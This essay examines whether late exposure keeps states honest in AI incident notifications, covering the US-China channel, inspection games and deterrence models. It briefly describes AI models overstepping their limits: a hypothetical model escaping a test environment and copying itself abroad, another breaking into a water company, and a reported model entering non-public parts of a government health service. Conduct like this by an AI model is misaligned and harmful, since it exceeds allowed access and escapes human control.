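# Checking AI notifications afterwards: whether late exposure keeps states honest

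## What AI notifications are and how later events can confirm them

An AI notification is a message in which one state (the notifying state) tells another (the receiving state) about an event in the development or use of artificial intelligence. It might be a large training run (the weeks or months of computation that turn data into a working model), the discovery that a model can do something dangerous, or an accident. Nuclear powers have exchanged similar messages about missile tests and military exercises since the Cold War. The United States and China, which lead the world in AI, did not agree to set up a channel for AI incidents until September 2026.

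Much of what states might report to each other about AI cannot be seen from outside at the time. A government told of an accident in a rival's laboratory has no satellite image to check the message against, and a government told nothing cannot know whether an accident has been concealed. Evidence that confirms or contradicts a notification may emerge months or years later, when a company releases the model, a researcher publishes a paper, a victim abroad finds out who broke into its network, or an employee resigns and talks. Does the prospect of such exposure keep the notifying state honest, and how late can the evidence arrive and still give the receiving state good reason to feel safe?

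### Confidence-building measures

Notifications are one type of what diplomats call confidence-building measures. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop run by OpenAI and a security research group at Berkeley, adopts a definition of them as measures that "address, prevent, or resolve uncertainties among states". Its examples include telephone hotlines for nuclear crises, inviting foreign observers to military exercises, rules for how adversarial navies behave around each other at sea, and the exchange of data on troop movements under the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe. These measures aim to prevent misperception, which Shoker and colleagues count among the causes of both World Wars. They are often voluntary and easy to amend or abandon, so governments that distrust each other too much to sign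 a treaty can start with them instead.

A notification gives the receiving state an explanation before it has to guess. For example, a government about to test a missile tells its rival the date and the launch area. When the missile is launched, the rival's officers compare their radar data with the message. The comparison takes minutes and also tests the message, since a launch from the wrong place or on the wrong day exposes the sender at once. Troop exercises can be checked in much the same way, because columns of vehicles show up in satellite pictures and invited observers can count them.

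AI development offers far less to compare. A data centre uses a great deal of electricity and looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The trained model is a file that its developer can copy, move, or use internally without ever releasing it (a withheld model). Shoker and colleagues point out that new capabilities often come to light only when testers probe a model after training, so the developer may not know what it has made. A government could report a training run accurately in March and learn in June that it would have described the resulting model very differently. Since most developers are private companies, the state that signs the notification will usually be passing on what a firm has told it.

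Governments also dislike revealing their capabilities. Shoker and colleagues see a partial way around this, because safety research is largely separate from performance research and states could share the first while protecting the second. But accident reports can reveal capabilities too, since an explanation of how a model broke out of a test environment also shows how capable the model is.

### The US-China channel

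The first official talks on AI between Washington and Beijing took place in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes their short life mainly to staffing. It says generalist diplomats and White House officials ran the talks without institutions that had both technical knowledge of frontier models (the most capable ones) and authority over them, and that the channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. More than two years then passed without an official dialogue. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls this gap remarkable given the pace of AI development.

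President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 reopened the matter. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman announced that Trump and President Xi had agreed to hold government-to-government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US government made no matching statement at the time, which Asia Society saw as an early sign that the two governments were not equally prepared.

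Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September brought firmer commitments. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that economic officials had discussed early warnings of potential threats at meetings in New York before the visit. The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. Xinhua published Beijing's account, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), on 26 September. Both announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and an agreement to set up a bilateral channel for communicating about incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication.

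*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two accounts differ. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing promised it "in November 2026". The White House also wrote of "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing kept the ordinary term. The difference in terms may be only a matter of vocabulary, but it could become a disagreement about scope if American officials came to treat the channel as reserved for the most advanced systems.

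The announcements do not explain how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, immediately noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the threshold was still undefined and that there was no public information on who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. The two governments have published no deadline for sending a notification after an event. EconoTimes also relays Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

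The agreement covers only incidents, so neither state has promised to report a large training run or a newly discovered capability. The published terms also include no way to check whether a message is accurate.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who took a leading part in the negotiations, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing models and to set up direct alerts for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump had agreed to the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

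Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day Bessent said that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It remains unclear whether officials also held the separate AI exchange due that month. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a date for the exchange, and they may count the leaders' conversation as fulfilling it.

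### A design without a check

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a paper by Elmgren and Koh from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sketched a fuller design after the Beijing summit. They base it on the poor record of existing lines. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the air collision near Hainan Island in 2001. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and China left it unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Elmgren and Koh would therefore have civilian agencies run the new line and keep it in use with routine messages. One option pairs the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing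 body, with China's Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, its lead AI regulator.

The channel would be voluntary, narrow and for communication only. It would carry factual, technical information about AI incidents. Elmgren and Koh define these as discrete events in which a system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent large-scale response. Theft of a model by criminals or a loss of control could qualify, but a gradual decline in a model's performance would not. The two governments would handle clearly hostile acts by either state elsewhere. The channel's limits are meant to make joining easier, since a government that takes on no enforceable commitments has less reason to stay out. If both governments fear the same accidents, neither has much incentive to demand concessions for joining.

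Nothing in this design checks whether a message is true. A receiving state with doubts could ask a technical question, but Elmgren and Koh exclude attribution and intelligence exchange from the channel, which governments would normally use to test a rival's account. This may do little harm in an emergency that threatens both countries, because the notifying state wants help and a false description would bring the wrong help. The two states' interests diverge when the truth would embarrass the notifying state or reveal a capability it would rather keep secret.

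Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a later IAPS proposal, comes closer to providing a check on notifications. It recommends a standing forum modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. The forum would provide for shared definitions, routine information sharing, notification procedures, and consultation and review after an incident. The receiving state could use such a review to compare late evidence with the original notification, if the other side agreed to discuss it.

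### False, withheld and unknowing

Suppose an AI model breaks out of a company's test environment and copies itself to servers abroad. The company's government may send a false notification, reporting that engineers contained the fault within an hour when the copies in fact ran for nine days. It may know what happened and deliberately send nothing. Or it may send nothing because it does not know, either because the company did not report the incident or because the company's own engineers never noticed it.

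The American and Chinese governments could well be unaware of AI incidents in their own countries. Elmgren and Koh describe incident reporting within each country as underdeveloped, although some jurisdictions now require developers to report incidents. In the United States, CAISI examines frontier models only by voluntary agreement with the companies, according to Asia Society. The American executive order of June 2026 encourages but does not require developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before a release. Those reviews focus on the cyber capabilities of models that are nearly ready for the public, so they could miss an accident during training. In China, several ministries and agencies share responsibility for AI, and none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

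The cause of a failure matters because the threat of exposure only affects decisions. It can discourage a government from lying or keeping quiet, but it can get a government to report what it does not know only indirectly, by giving it a reason to watch its own companies more closely. However, if the receiving state punishes lies but forgives ignorance, a government gains by not asking what its companies are doing, and one that did know can claim it did not.

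Late evidence will seldom settle whether a government knew about a training run it failed to report. A released model may prove that the run took place, but not what a minister knew at the time. Even a false notification need not be a lie, since officials may pass on a company's mistakes in good faith. But a false notification is easier to expose than silence because it contains dates and figures that later facts can contradict, so a state that means to deceive has some reason to send nothing.

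### How hidden events come to light

The receiving state can later learn about events in four main ways, which do not all cover the same events. Released models mainly reveal training runs and capabilities. Once outsiders can use a model, they can measure what it does and from that estimate how much computation went into it and perhaps when it was trained. Published papers provide similar information by describing methods, sizes and results, but their authors choose what to include and when to publish.

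Accidents are more likely to surface through outside victims or investigators. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. An event of this kind could surface through the service's operator, which may hold its own records that the developer does not control.

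The fourth route is insiders, who can speak to any of these events. They can also sometimes reveal what officials knew, so they are the most likely source of evidence that a state deliberately stayed silent. However, their testimony depends on one person deciding to talk, and the receiving state may struggle to verify it.

All four routes can vindicate a truthful state as well as expose a dishonest one. If a government reports a training run in spring and the company releases a matching model in autumn, the government gains some credibility. A report that nothing happened is harder to confirm, because no single event can do so. The receiving state can only wait to see whether anything contradicts the report, and estimate how likely a contradiction would have been if the report were false.

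### The parts of the delay

The exposure lag is the time from an event until the receiving state learns of it from a source other than the notification. The response time is how long that state then needs to offset the event's effects.

| Stage | What happens | Days since the event |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A model under test in one country breaks into a water company's network in another | 0 |
| First trace | The water company's staff notice unfamiliar logins and put them down to ordinary crime | 20 |
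| Recognition | An investigator concludes that an AI system carried out the break-in | 110 |
| Attribution | Further evidence ties the system to a developer in the first country | 200 |
| Response | The receiving state finishes closing the same weakness in its other utilities | 260 |

The exposure lag here is 200 days and the response time is 60, so the receiving state's utilities remain vulnerable for 260 days. Which stage takes longest depends on the route. A released model can be attributed almost immediately because the company puts its name on it, but the first trace may not appear until the company chooses to release it. A break-in may leave a trace on the first day, but investigators may take a year to identify the culprit. A former employee can stay silent for years and then supply the trace, recognition and attribution in one conversation.

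The water company can repair its network as soon as it understands the weakness, even if no one yet knows who was responsible. But a complaint to the notifying state about a missing notification and any penalty have to wait for attribution.

### Deterrence and reassurance

Deterrence here means that the notifying state is more likely to report truthfully because it expects false reports to be exposed and to have consequences. Reassurance means that the receiving state comes to think, with good reason, that its rival is less likely to be concealing something dangerous. A delay in checking notifications can be short enough to deter false reports but much too long to reassure the receiving state.

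A state might finish training a model in January, find that it can break into power grids, and consider telling its rival that it has no such model. The state expects the developer to release the model eighteen months later, when outsiders will work out what it can do and when it was trained. If the lie were exposed, the state would lose a trade agreement that it expects to value as much then as now. If that loss outweighs what it would gain from secrecy, the state reports truthfully, and the delay has little effect on its decision.

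The receiving state needs six months to secure its grid. If its rival has lied, the state will learn the truth in month eighteen and be safe in month twenty-four, while the rival could have used the model from February. Late exposure protects the state only if the prospect of it deters the rival from lying, and the state has to judge that from outside. It would need to know that the rival expects to be found out, fears the penalty, and plans as far as eighteen months ahead. A leader who wants the advantage this year, or who expects to be out of office by next year, might lie and accept discovery.

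Fast exposure can fail in the opposite way, by protecting the receiving state without deterring the lie. Suppose the truth would come out within two weeks and the receiving state could secure its grid in a few days, before the notifying state was ready to use the model. The receiving state would have good reason to feel safe, but if nobody would penalize the lie, the notifying state would have little to lose by lying.

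## When the prospect of late exposure deters a false report

A state considering a false notification weighs a gain that starts at once against a penalty that may come much later. Suppose a developer has finished a large training run and its government is deciding whether to report it. Concealment is worth g to the government each month the secret lasts. After T months the developer releases the model, which ends the secret and, with probability p, exposes the concealment. If the concealment is exposed, the receiving state imposes a penalty of L. The government discounts the future at a rate of r per month, so a loss t months away counts e^(−rt) times as much as the same loss today.

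Discounted and added up over T months, the gains from concealment come to

(g / r) × (1 − e^(−rT))

and the expected penalty, seen from the day of the decision, comes to

p × L × e^(−rT).

The government does better to report truthfully if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gains. Multiplying both by e^(rT) and rearranging turns this condition into e^(rT) ≤ 1 + r p L / g. Taking logarithms then gives the longest exposure lag that still deters:

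T* = ln(1 + r p L / g) / r

Suppose g = 1, so that everything is measured in months of gain. With an even chance of punishment (p = 0.5), a penalty worth 20 months of gain (L = 20) and a monthly discount rate of 2 per cent (r = 0.02), T* is about nine months. At that rate, the government counts a loss one year away at 79 per cent of its full size. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them for a real government.

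| Chance of exposure and punishment | L = 20 | L = 40 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 2.0 months | 3.8 months | 9.1 months |
| p = 0.25 | 4.8 months | 9.1 months | 20.3 months |
| p = 0.5 | 9.1 months | 16.8 months | 34.7 months |
| p = 0.9 | 15.4 months | 27.1 months | 51.5 months |

Deterrence depends only on the product of p and L, so a one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 100 deters exactly as well as an even chance of a penalty of 20. A receiving state that cannot improve its chances of finding out could in principle compensate with a heavier penalty, but with diminishing returns. At even odds, a fivefold increase in L from 20 to 100 makes T* less than four times as long. In the earlier example of a model released after eighteen months, deterrence would require an expected penalty worth about 22 months of gain, which at even odds means an actual penalty of 43.

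Impatience has a fairly small effect on T*. In the base case, T* would be ten months for a government that did not discount the future at all, and seven months for one that counted a loss a year away at only 30 per cent of its full value. T* is limited mainly because the gains from a false report accumulate each month while the penalty stays the same size.

Among other simplifications, the calculation assumes that the gains stop at month T even if nobody discovers the lie. If the gains from an undiscovered lie continued forever, they would be worth 50 months of gain at this discount rate. The base-case penalty would then not deter the lie even if exposure came on the first day, because the government would have equal chances of losing 20 and keeping 50.

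The calculation also assumes that the date of exposure is known. If a leak or an investigation could expose the secret in any month, the government can compare one month's gain with that month's expected loss. It reports truthfully if the exposure rate, multiplied by the penalty and by the chance that exposure leads to punishment, is at least g. With an expected penalty of ten months' gain, the exposure rate would have to be at least 10 per cent a month. The discount rate does not matter here, because the government faces the same choice every month. In practice a government can also influence the odds of exposure, for instance by asking the developer to withhold the model.

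### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied this kind of problem since the early 1960s, first for arms control and later mostly for nuclear safeguards. In an inspection game, an operator, such as a nuclear plant manager, decides whether and when to break an agreed rule, and an inspector with limited resources decides when to look. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) distinguish games of "playing for time", where the operator wants a violation to last as long as possible, from games with a critical time, after which detection is useless. Playing for time better fits a state that gains from each month its secret lasts.

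Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, use the example of a plant manager who saves money by letting sewage run into a river. The inspector may visit once during a fixed period, at a time the manager does not know, and an inspection at the end of the period is certain to catch any violation still running. The manager's payoff is the time between the start of the violation and its detection, and the inspector loses the same amount. Both choose their dates at random, because a manager who knew the date of the visit could start dumping just after it, and an inspector who knew when the dumping began would visit immediately afterwards.

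If the visit detects every violation and never raises a false alarm, the manager starts dumping on the first day with probability 1/e, or 37 per cent, and the expected length of the violation is also 37 per cent of the period. Over a year that is 4.4 months, compared with twelve if there were no visit before the final inspection. If the visit misses half of all violations and false alarms are negligible, the formula gives 7.3 months.

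Part of this effect comes from surprise. Avenhaus and Canty published a model in 2005, which Avenhaus and Krieger restate, where the operator sees each inspection and can decide afterwards whether to start cheating. With one reliable inspection during the year, cheating then goes undetected for an expected six months, because the inspector can do no better than inspect halfway through the year.

The Avenhaus–Canty model also allows the operator to obey the rules, which makes it possible to ask about deterrence. A violation earns a fixed amount for each month it lasts and costs a fixed penalty once detected. Suppose there are k inspections before the final one, each misses a violation with probability β, and there are no false alarms. The operator obeys if

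penalty / monthly gain > length of the period / (1 + k(1 − β)).

The right-hand side is the expected time to detection when both players choose their dates optimally. So, as in the calculation above but without discounting, deterrence requires the expected lag to be shorter than the penalty measured in months of gain. If the period is 24 months and the penalty is worth ten months of gain, two inspections that each miss half of all violations give an expected lag of twelve months, and the operator cheats. A third such inspection cuts the lag to 9.6 months, and the operator obeys.

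False alarms weaken deterrence because they harm honest operators too. If they make the operator in this example lose half a month of gain per inspection on average, the threshold rises from 9.6 to 10.5 months and the operator cheats after all. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, studied a close variant with two inspections and concluded that planners of nuclear inspections could ignore false alarms because the expected loss from them should be very small. That is less certain for AI. A government has less reason to be honest if it expects its rival to misread a released model and accuse it of lying whatever it reports.

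Both games also favor the inspector more than AI notifications are likely to. They end with an inspection that cannot fail, whereas a withheld model may never come out. They also let the inspector choose when to look, whereas the developer decides when to release a model, so the side with something to hide has some control over the lag. Open-ended games avoid the need for a final inspection. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) considers an endless series of periods with discounted payoffs and finds that it is enough to know how long the inspector's test takes on average to raise an alarm, with and without a violation. If that carried over to AI, a receiving state could use the average exposure lag to judge its chances of deterring its rival, without knowing when any particular secret would come out.

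### Repeated games with late evidence

States that agree to notify each other expect to do so for years, so the receiving state can also punish a lie by withdrawing its cooperation in later rounds. The central results of the theory of repeated games, known as folk theorems, show that this kind of threat can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium if the players care enough about the future. In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing its behavior alone. The early versions of these theorems assumed that each player sees what the others did as soon as the round ends.

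Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, proved that cooperation can survive without that assumption. In their simplest case, evidence always arrives within some maximum number of rounds. If two states exchange reports every month and the truth about each report emerges within twelve months, they can divide the months into thirteen separate series. One series contains this January, February of next year, March of the year after, and so on. The states respond only to what happened earlier in the same series. All the evidence about one month's reports arrives before the next month in that series, so each series works like a game without delay.

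A twelve-month lag requires states to be more patient, because the next turn in a series is thirteen months away. Suppose cooperation without a lag required each state to value next month at least half as much as this one. With a twelve-month lag, it would have to value next month at least 95 per cent as much as this one, and with a 24-month lag, at least 97 per cent. Under the same assumption, a state with the discount rate used earlier (2 per cent a month) could tolerate a lag of up to 33 months.

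This looks more generous than the nine months of the first calculation because the penalties add up. A state that lies every month for a year before the first lie comes to light has cheated in twelve series, and it faces a separate punishment in each. In the first calculation, the penalty was the same however long the lie had lasted. If it were instead worth four months of gain for every month of concealment, and the chance of incurring it were still one half, exposure would deter at lags of up to about 63 months. The penalty would then have reached 250 months of gain, and it is hard to imagine any government imposing that. But the receiving state has good reason to announce that longer concealment will bring a larger penalty.

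Evidence may also take arbitrarily long to arrive, or never arrive. To handle this, Fudenberg and colleagues have each player wait to respond until both have very probably seen the evidence, and ignore any that arrives later. The delay also matters because neither player knows whether the other has seen the same evidence, so a state that retaliates on the day it finds out may appear to be the one breaking the agreement.

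For two players, the theorem holds if the evidence is almost perfectly accurate when it arrives and the chance that it never arrives is small enough. A player who will probably never be found out can pursue its immediate gain in each round. The theorem also assumes that every piece of evidence is dated, so that the players know which round it belongs to. A leaked document may well be dated, but a released model may not be, and if outsiders cannot tell when the developer trained it, they may struggle to connect it to a particular notification.

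In a second version with any number of players, Fudenberg and colleagues allow less accurate evidence but let the players tell each other what they have seen, through messages that travel faster than the evidence. The United States and China could exchange such messages in the standing forum that Godek and Elmgren propose for them, if the two governments were willing to discuss old notifications there.

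Delay can even help. Obara and Bhaskar (2019), in *Reputation and Information Lag*, model a firm that sells to a succession of customers, each of whom buys only once. The firm can save money by making less effort, and the quality of each product becomes public after a random delay. Even a careful firm sometimes turns out a bad product. Customers must still punish bad results some of the time, or the firm would have no reason to be careful, so a careful firm is sometimes punished by mistake and loses part of the value of cooperation. When evidence arrives late, the threat of one punishment can keep the firm careful throughout the wait, so customers need to punish less often.

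If mistaken punishments reduce the value of full cooperation by 40 per cent when evidence is immediate, a fixed delay of one round cuts the loss to 20 per cent for a very patient firm. If the evidence instead arrives either immediately or after two rounds, with equal probability, the average delay is the same but the loss is 23 per cent. Obara and Bhaskar prove the general result that, provided the firm is patient enough, longer delays raise the best payoff it can reach and more variable delays lower it. Late evidence about an AI model will often be ambiguous, so a fixed schedule, such as a joint review of all notifications a year after they were sent, would be better than relying on evidence that appears whenever a company publishes something.

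All these theorems show that honest reporting can be stable, not that it will happen. The same games usually have another equilibrium in which nobody cooperates because nobody expects anyone else to. The games also repeat the same round indefinitely, so no single lie can change the stakes of later rounds.

### Detection without a response

Every result so far depends on somebody imposing the penalty. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, doubted that anybody would. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if the violator expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He considered four consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military steps to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and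 steps that go further than restoration. He developed the argument in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) quotes at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

Iklé expected little from world opinion because people soon forget violations. He thought economic and political sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and that the injured country might drop them to protect long-term policies it cared about more. Restoring the military balance would not deter a violator either, because one that risks only a return to the starting position can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the calculation above, a purely restorative response makes L zero. T* is then also zero, because exposure stops the gains but the violator keeps what it has already collected.

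Iklé wanted punishment that left the violator worse off than if it had complied, but he acknowledged that the injured country would have to accept a "double sacrifice", spending more on its own defence and risking a faster arms race. Late exposure makes such punishment harder. Eighteen months after a false notification, the two states may have signed a trade agreement that the receiving government does not want to lose, and the officials who relied on the notification may have moved to other jobs. The penalty L may therefore shrink as T grows, and T* would then be shorter than the formula gives.

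Roberts revisited Iklé's argument forty years later and found a mixed record. Governments had created mechanisms Iklé had not foreseen for dealing with violations, including permanent commissions, regular treaty conferences and a role for the UN Security Council. They had also learned more about when sanctions work, and could aim them at individual companies. But Roberts found few cases in which outside pressure had brought a violator back into compliance without a change of regime. Allies had also come to distrust American evidence of violations, or had found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it.

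Washington and Beijing have announced no penalty for a false message on their incident channel, so Iklé's question is open there too. Some penalty may follow without an announcement. Iklé expected a proven violation to change how the injured country saw the violator, and a state caught in one lie can expect its rival to discount its later notifications, which the rival can easily do. But the liar loses only as much as it values being believed, which may be little if it does not expect to need help in an emergency.

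A more recent version of the dispute concerns exposure on its own. In 2021 General David Berger, then commandant of the US Marine Corps, proposed "deterrence by detection", the idea that an adversary will hold back if it knows that the United States can see and publicise whatever it does. Trachtenberg (2026), in *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control*, reprints a 2023 reply that calls the idea a mirage. His main example is Ukraine, which Russia invaded in February 2022 even though the United States had published an unusually large amount of intelligence about Russian troops and plans. President Putin had said in public that he expected sanctions, so he had already taken them into account. Trachtenberg also cites arms control violations that continued after the United States had exposed them.

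Supporters of disclosure can cite November 2022, when reports based on American intelligence warned of an Iranian attack on Saudi Arabia or Iraq and no attack followed. Nobody outside Tehran can tell whether the warning was the reason. Trachtenberg accepts that disclosure sometimes helps, and that it forced Russia to change some tactics, but insists that a state will act whenever it expects to gain more than it loses.

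That is the same inequality as before, so the Ukrainian case counts against relying on a high p without a sufficient L, but not against the rest of the theory. The case also doesn't compare well with AI notifications. Russia's invasion did not depend on secrecy and could not have stayed secret for long, so Russia lost little from publicity. A state that conceals an AI capability may be relying on its rival not to prepare, and exposure would at least end that advantage. But the state would keep what it had gained in the preceding months, so Iklé's demand for a real penalty applies to AI as well.

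### A prize that puts the winner out of reach

Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that a government might expect a concealed AI project to give it such a lead in weapons, intelligence or the economy that its rival could no longer impose any penalty that matters. If it expects to reach that point in month ten, the prospect of exposure in month twelve does not deter it, however heavy the planned penalty.

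Even a small chance of such a prize can change whether a government reports truthfully. In the base case with a lag of six months, the gains from concealment are worth 5.7 and the expected penalty is 8.9, so the government reports truthfully. But if the project might also, by month six, yield a prize worth 100 months of ordinary gain and protect the government from punishment, a chance of just over 3 per cent is enough to make concealment the better choice.

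*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) studies a related game in which inspectors must detect a violation within a critical time, the longest that detection can take if the agreement is to meet its objectives. The paper works out when inspections can still deter under that constraint. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, the International Atomic Energy Agency bases such intervals for nuclear safeguards on how long a state would need to turn material into the metal parts of a bomb, and they range from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. Nobody has agreed comparable figures for AI, where the interval would depend on how quickly a state could turn a new capability into a lasting advantage.

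The problem may affect only some notifications. A state gains no decisive advantage by hiding a laboratory accident, and the US-China channel covers only incidents. Most training runs produce a model only somewhat better than the last one. Even a state that pulled far ahead in AI might still face a rival with nuclear weapons, so it could not count on escaping every penalty. But governments cannot rely on late exposure to deter a project's backers if they sincerely believe it will be decisive, which is the case that worries governments most. The receiving state would have to discover the false report before the critical time has passed, which requires checks that work while the project is under way.

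### Leaders and companies

The calculation treats the state as a single decision-maker that collects the gains and later bears the penalty. But a leader may have left office by the time the truth comes out. An American president who hides something in January of the final year in office knows that the penalty for an exposure eighteen months later will fall on a successor, so it is zero for the president personally.

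A fixed date of departure can remove deterrence completely, but ordinary uncertainty about staying in power barely reduces it. Suppose a leader has a 2 per cent chance of losing office each month, and that losing office ends both the gains and the fear of punishment. This has the same effect as raising the discount rate from 2 to 4 per cent, and T* falls only from 9.1 months to 8.4. With a 4 per cent chance, it falls to 7.8. Deterrence would be weaker in Washington, where presidents have fixed terms, than in Beijing.

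However, leaders rarely act alone. Officials, officers and party colleagues who expect to stay have their own reasons to avoid a scandal that will break after the leader has gone, and the leader needs some of them to help with the concealment. Turnover in the receiving state matters much less. In Obara and Bhaskar's model, each customer appears only once, but the firm still behaves well because it will be there when the evidence arrives and later customers know its record. Similarly, a new government in the receiving state can punish an old lie if its predecessor kept the notification and the new government cares about the lie.

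Companies raise a similar problem, because whoever gains from concealment may not be the one who suffers the consequences. Roberts noted that arms control already extended to private industry by 2001, since some banned activities could take place in private facilities. An AI company that hides an accident from its own government keeps its customers and avoids a costly investigation, while the government suffers most of the diplomatic damage if the truth comes out. If the company bears only a tenth of the base-case penalty, the longest lag that still deters it falls from nine months to one month.

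The home government can correct this by making the company bear more of the loss, for example through fines for late reporting or by withholding public contracts. Foreign governments can do the same with sanctions on the company itself. The home government has less reason to act if its rival excuses it for not knowing what the company did.

A company's interests can also favour exposure. A government that wants to hide a capability would like the developer to withhold the model, but the developer has spent a great deal on training and earns nothing from customers until it releases the model. Commercial pressure may therefore shorten the lag before exposure for a model that a company can sell. It does not speed up the exposure of an accident, which the company would usually prefer to keep quiet for as long as its government would.

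## How long a delay still supports reassurance

The receiving state can see only whether evidence of a concealed event has turned up, not how its rival weighs the gains from a lie against the penalty. Each month without such evidence makes concealment a little less likely, because any secret would have had another month to come out.

### What a quiet year proves

Suppose the receiving state starts with a suspicion of q, the probability that its rival has concealed a certain event, such as a large training run. If there is a secret, it comes out at an exposure rate of λ per month, so the chance that it is still hidden after t months is e^(−λt). If there is no secret, nothing comes out. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives the suspicion that remains after t quiet months:

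q e^(−λt) / (1 − q + q e^(−λt))

Suppose 30 of 100 rivals are hiding something (q = 0.3) and secrets take six months on average to surface (λ = 1/6). After a year, about four of the 30 secrets are still hidden. The receiving state has then heard nothing about 74 rivals, the 70 honest ones and these four, so its suspicion of each has fallen from 30 per cent to about 5 per cent. If secrets take 24 months on average to surface, about 18 are still hidden after a year, and suspicion has fallen only to about 21 per cent.

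The necessary wait is proportional to the average exposure lag. Reducing suspicion from 30 to 5 per cent takes about 2.1 times the average lag, or 13 months in the first case and 50 months in the second.

Some events never surface. A developer may delete a model without releasing it, or an accident may harm nobody outside the company. If a share u of concealed events stays hidden forever, the chance that a secret is still hidden after t months is u + (1 − u)e^(−λt), which never drops below u. Suspicion therefore has a floor:

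q u / (1 − q + q u)

With q = 0.3 and u = 0.4, suspicion starts at 30 per cent and can fall no lower than about 15 per cent. The table shows how it falls.

| Average lag of events that surface | Share that never surfaces | 6 quiet months | 12 quiet months | 24 quiet months | 48 quiet months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | none | 14% | 5% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 24 months | none | 25% | 21% | 14% | 5% |
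| 6 months | 40% | 21% | 17% | 15% | 15% |
| 24 months | 40% | 27% | 25% | 21% | 17% |

The receiving state has to estimate λ and u, and it will probably be too optimistic, because it can measure the lag only for events that have already come out. Suppose a large number of concealed events took place exactly a year ago. If their true average lag is 24 months, 39 per cent of them will have come out by now, after an average of 5.5 months. If the true average is six months, 86 per cent will have come out, after an average of 4.1 months. The receiving state doesn't know how many events are still hidden, so the two cases look much the same to it. A rival is also more likely to hide events that it expects to stay hidden.

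No formula can settle how low suspicion has to fall. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, when seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley treats both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Governments would face a similar choice over AI. A government could accept a 5 per cent suspicion of an unreported accident, but the same level might be far too high for a model that can shut down a power grid.

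### What silence leaves out

Even a long period without evidence of cheating reassures a state only about the past. After twelve months in which nothing has come to light, the state receiving notifications may be fairly sure that its rival had no secret training run under way a year ago, but a run that began last week would not have left a trace yet.

To defend itself, the receiving state needs to know whether its rival is hiding something now. Suppose a rival with no secret has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting one. If every secret eventually comes out, the state's estimate of the probability that the rival has a secret settles where this new risk cancels the reassurance from another quiet month. That level equals the monthly chance of a new secret multiplied by the average time secrets take to surface. It is 6 per cent if they take six months and 24 per cent if they take 24 months,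 and further quiet years do not reduce it.

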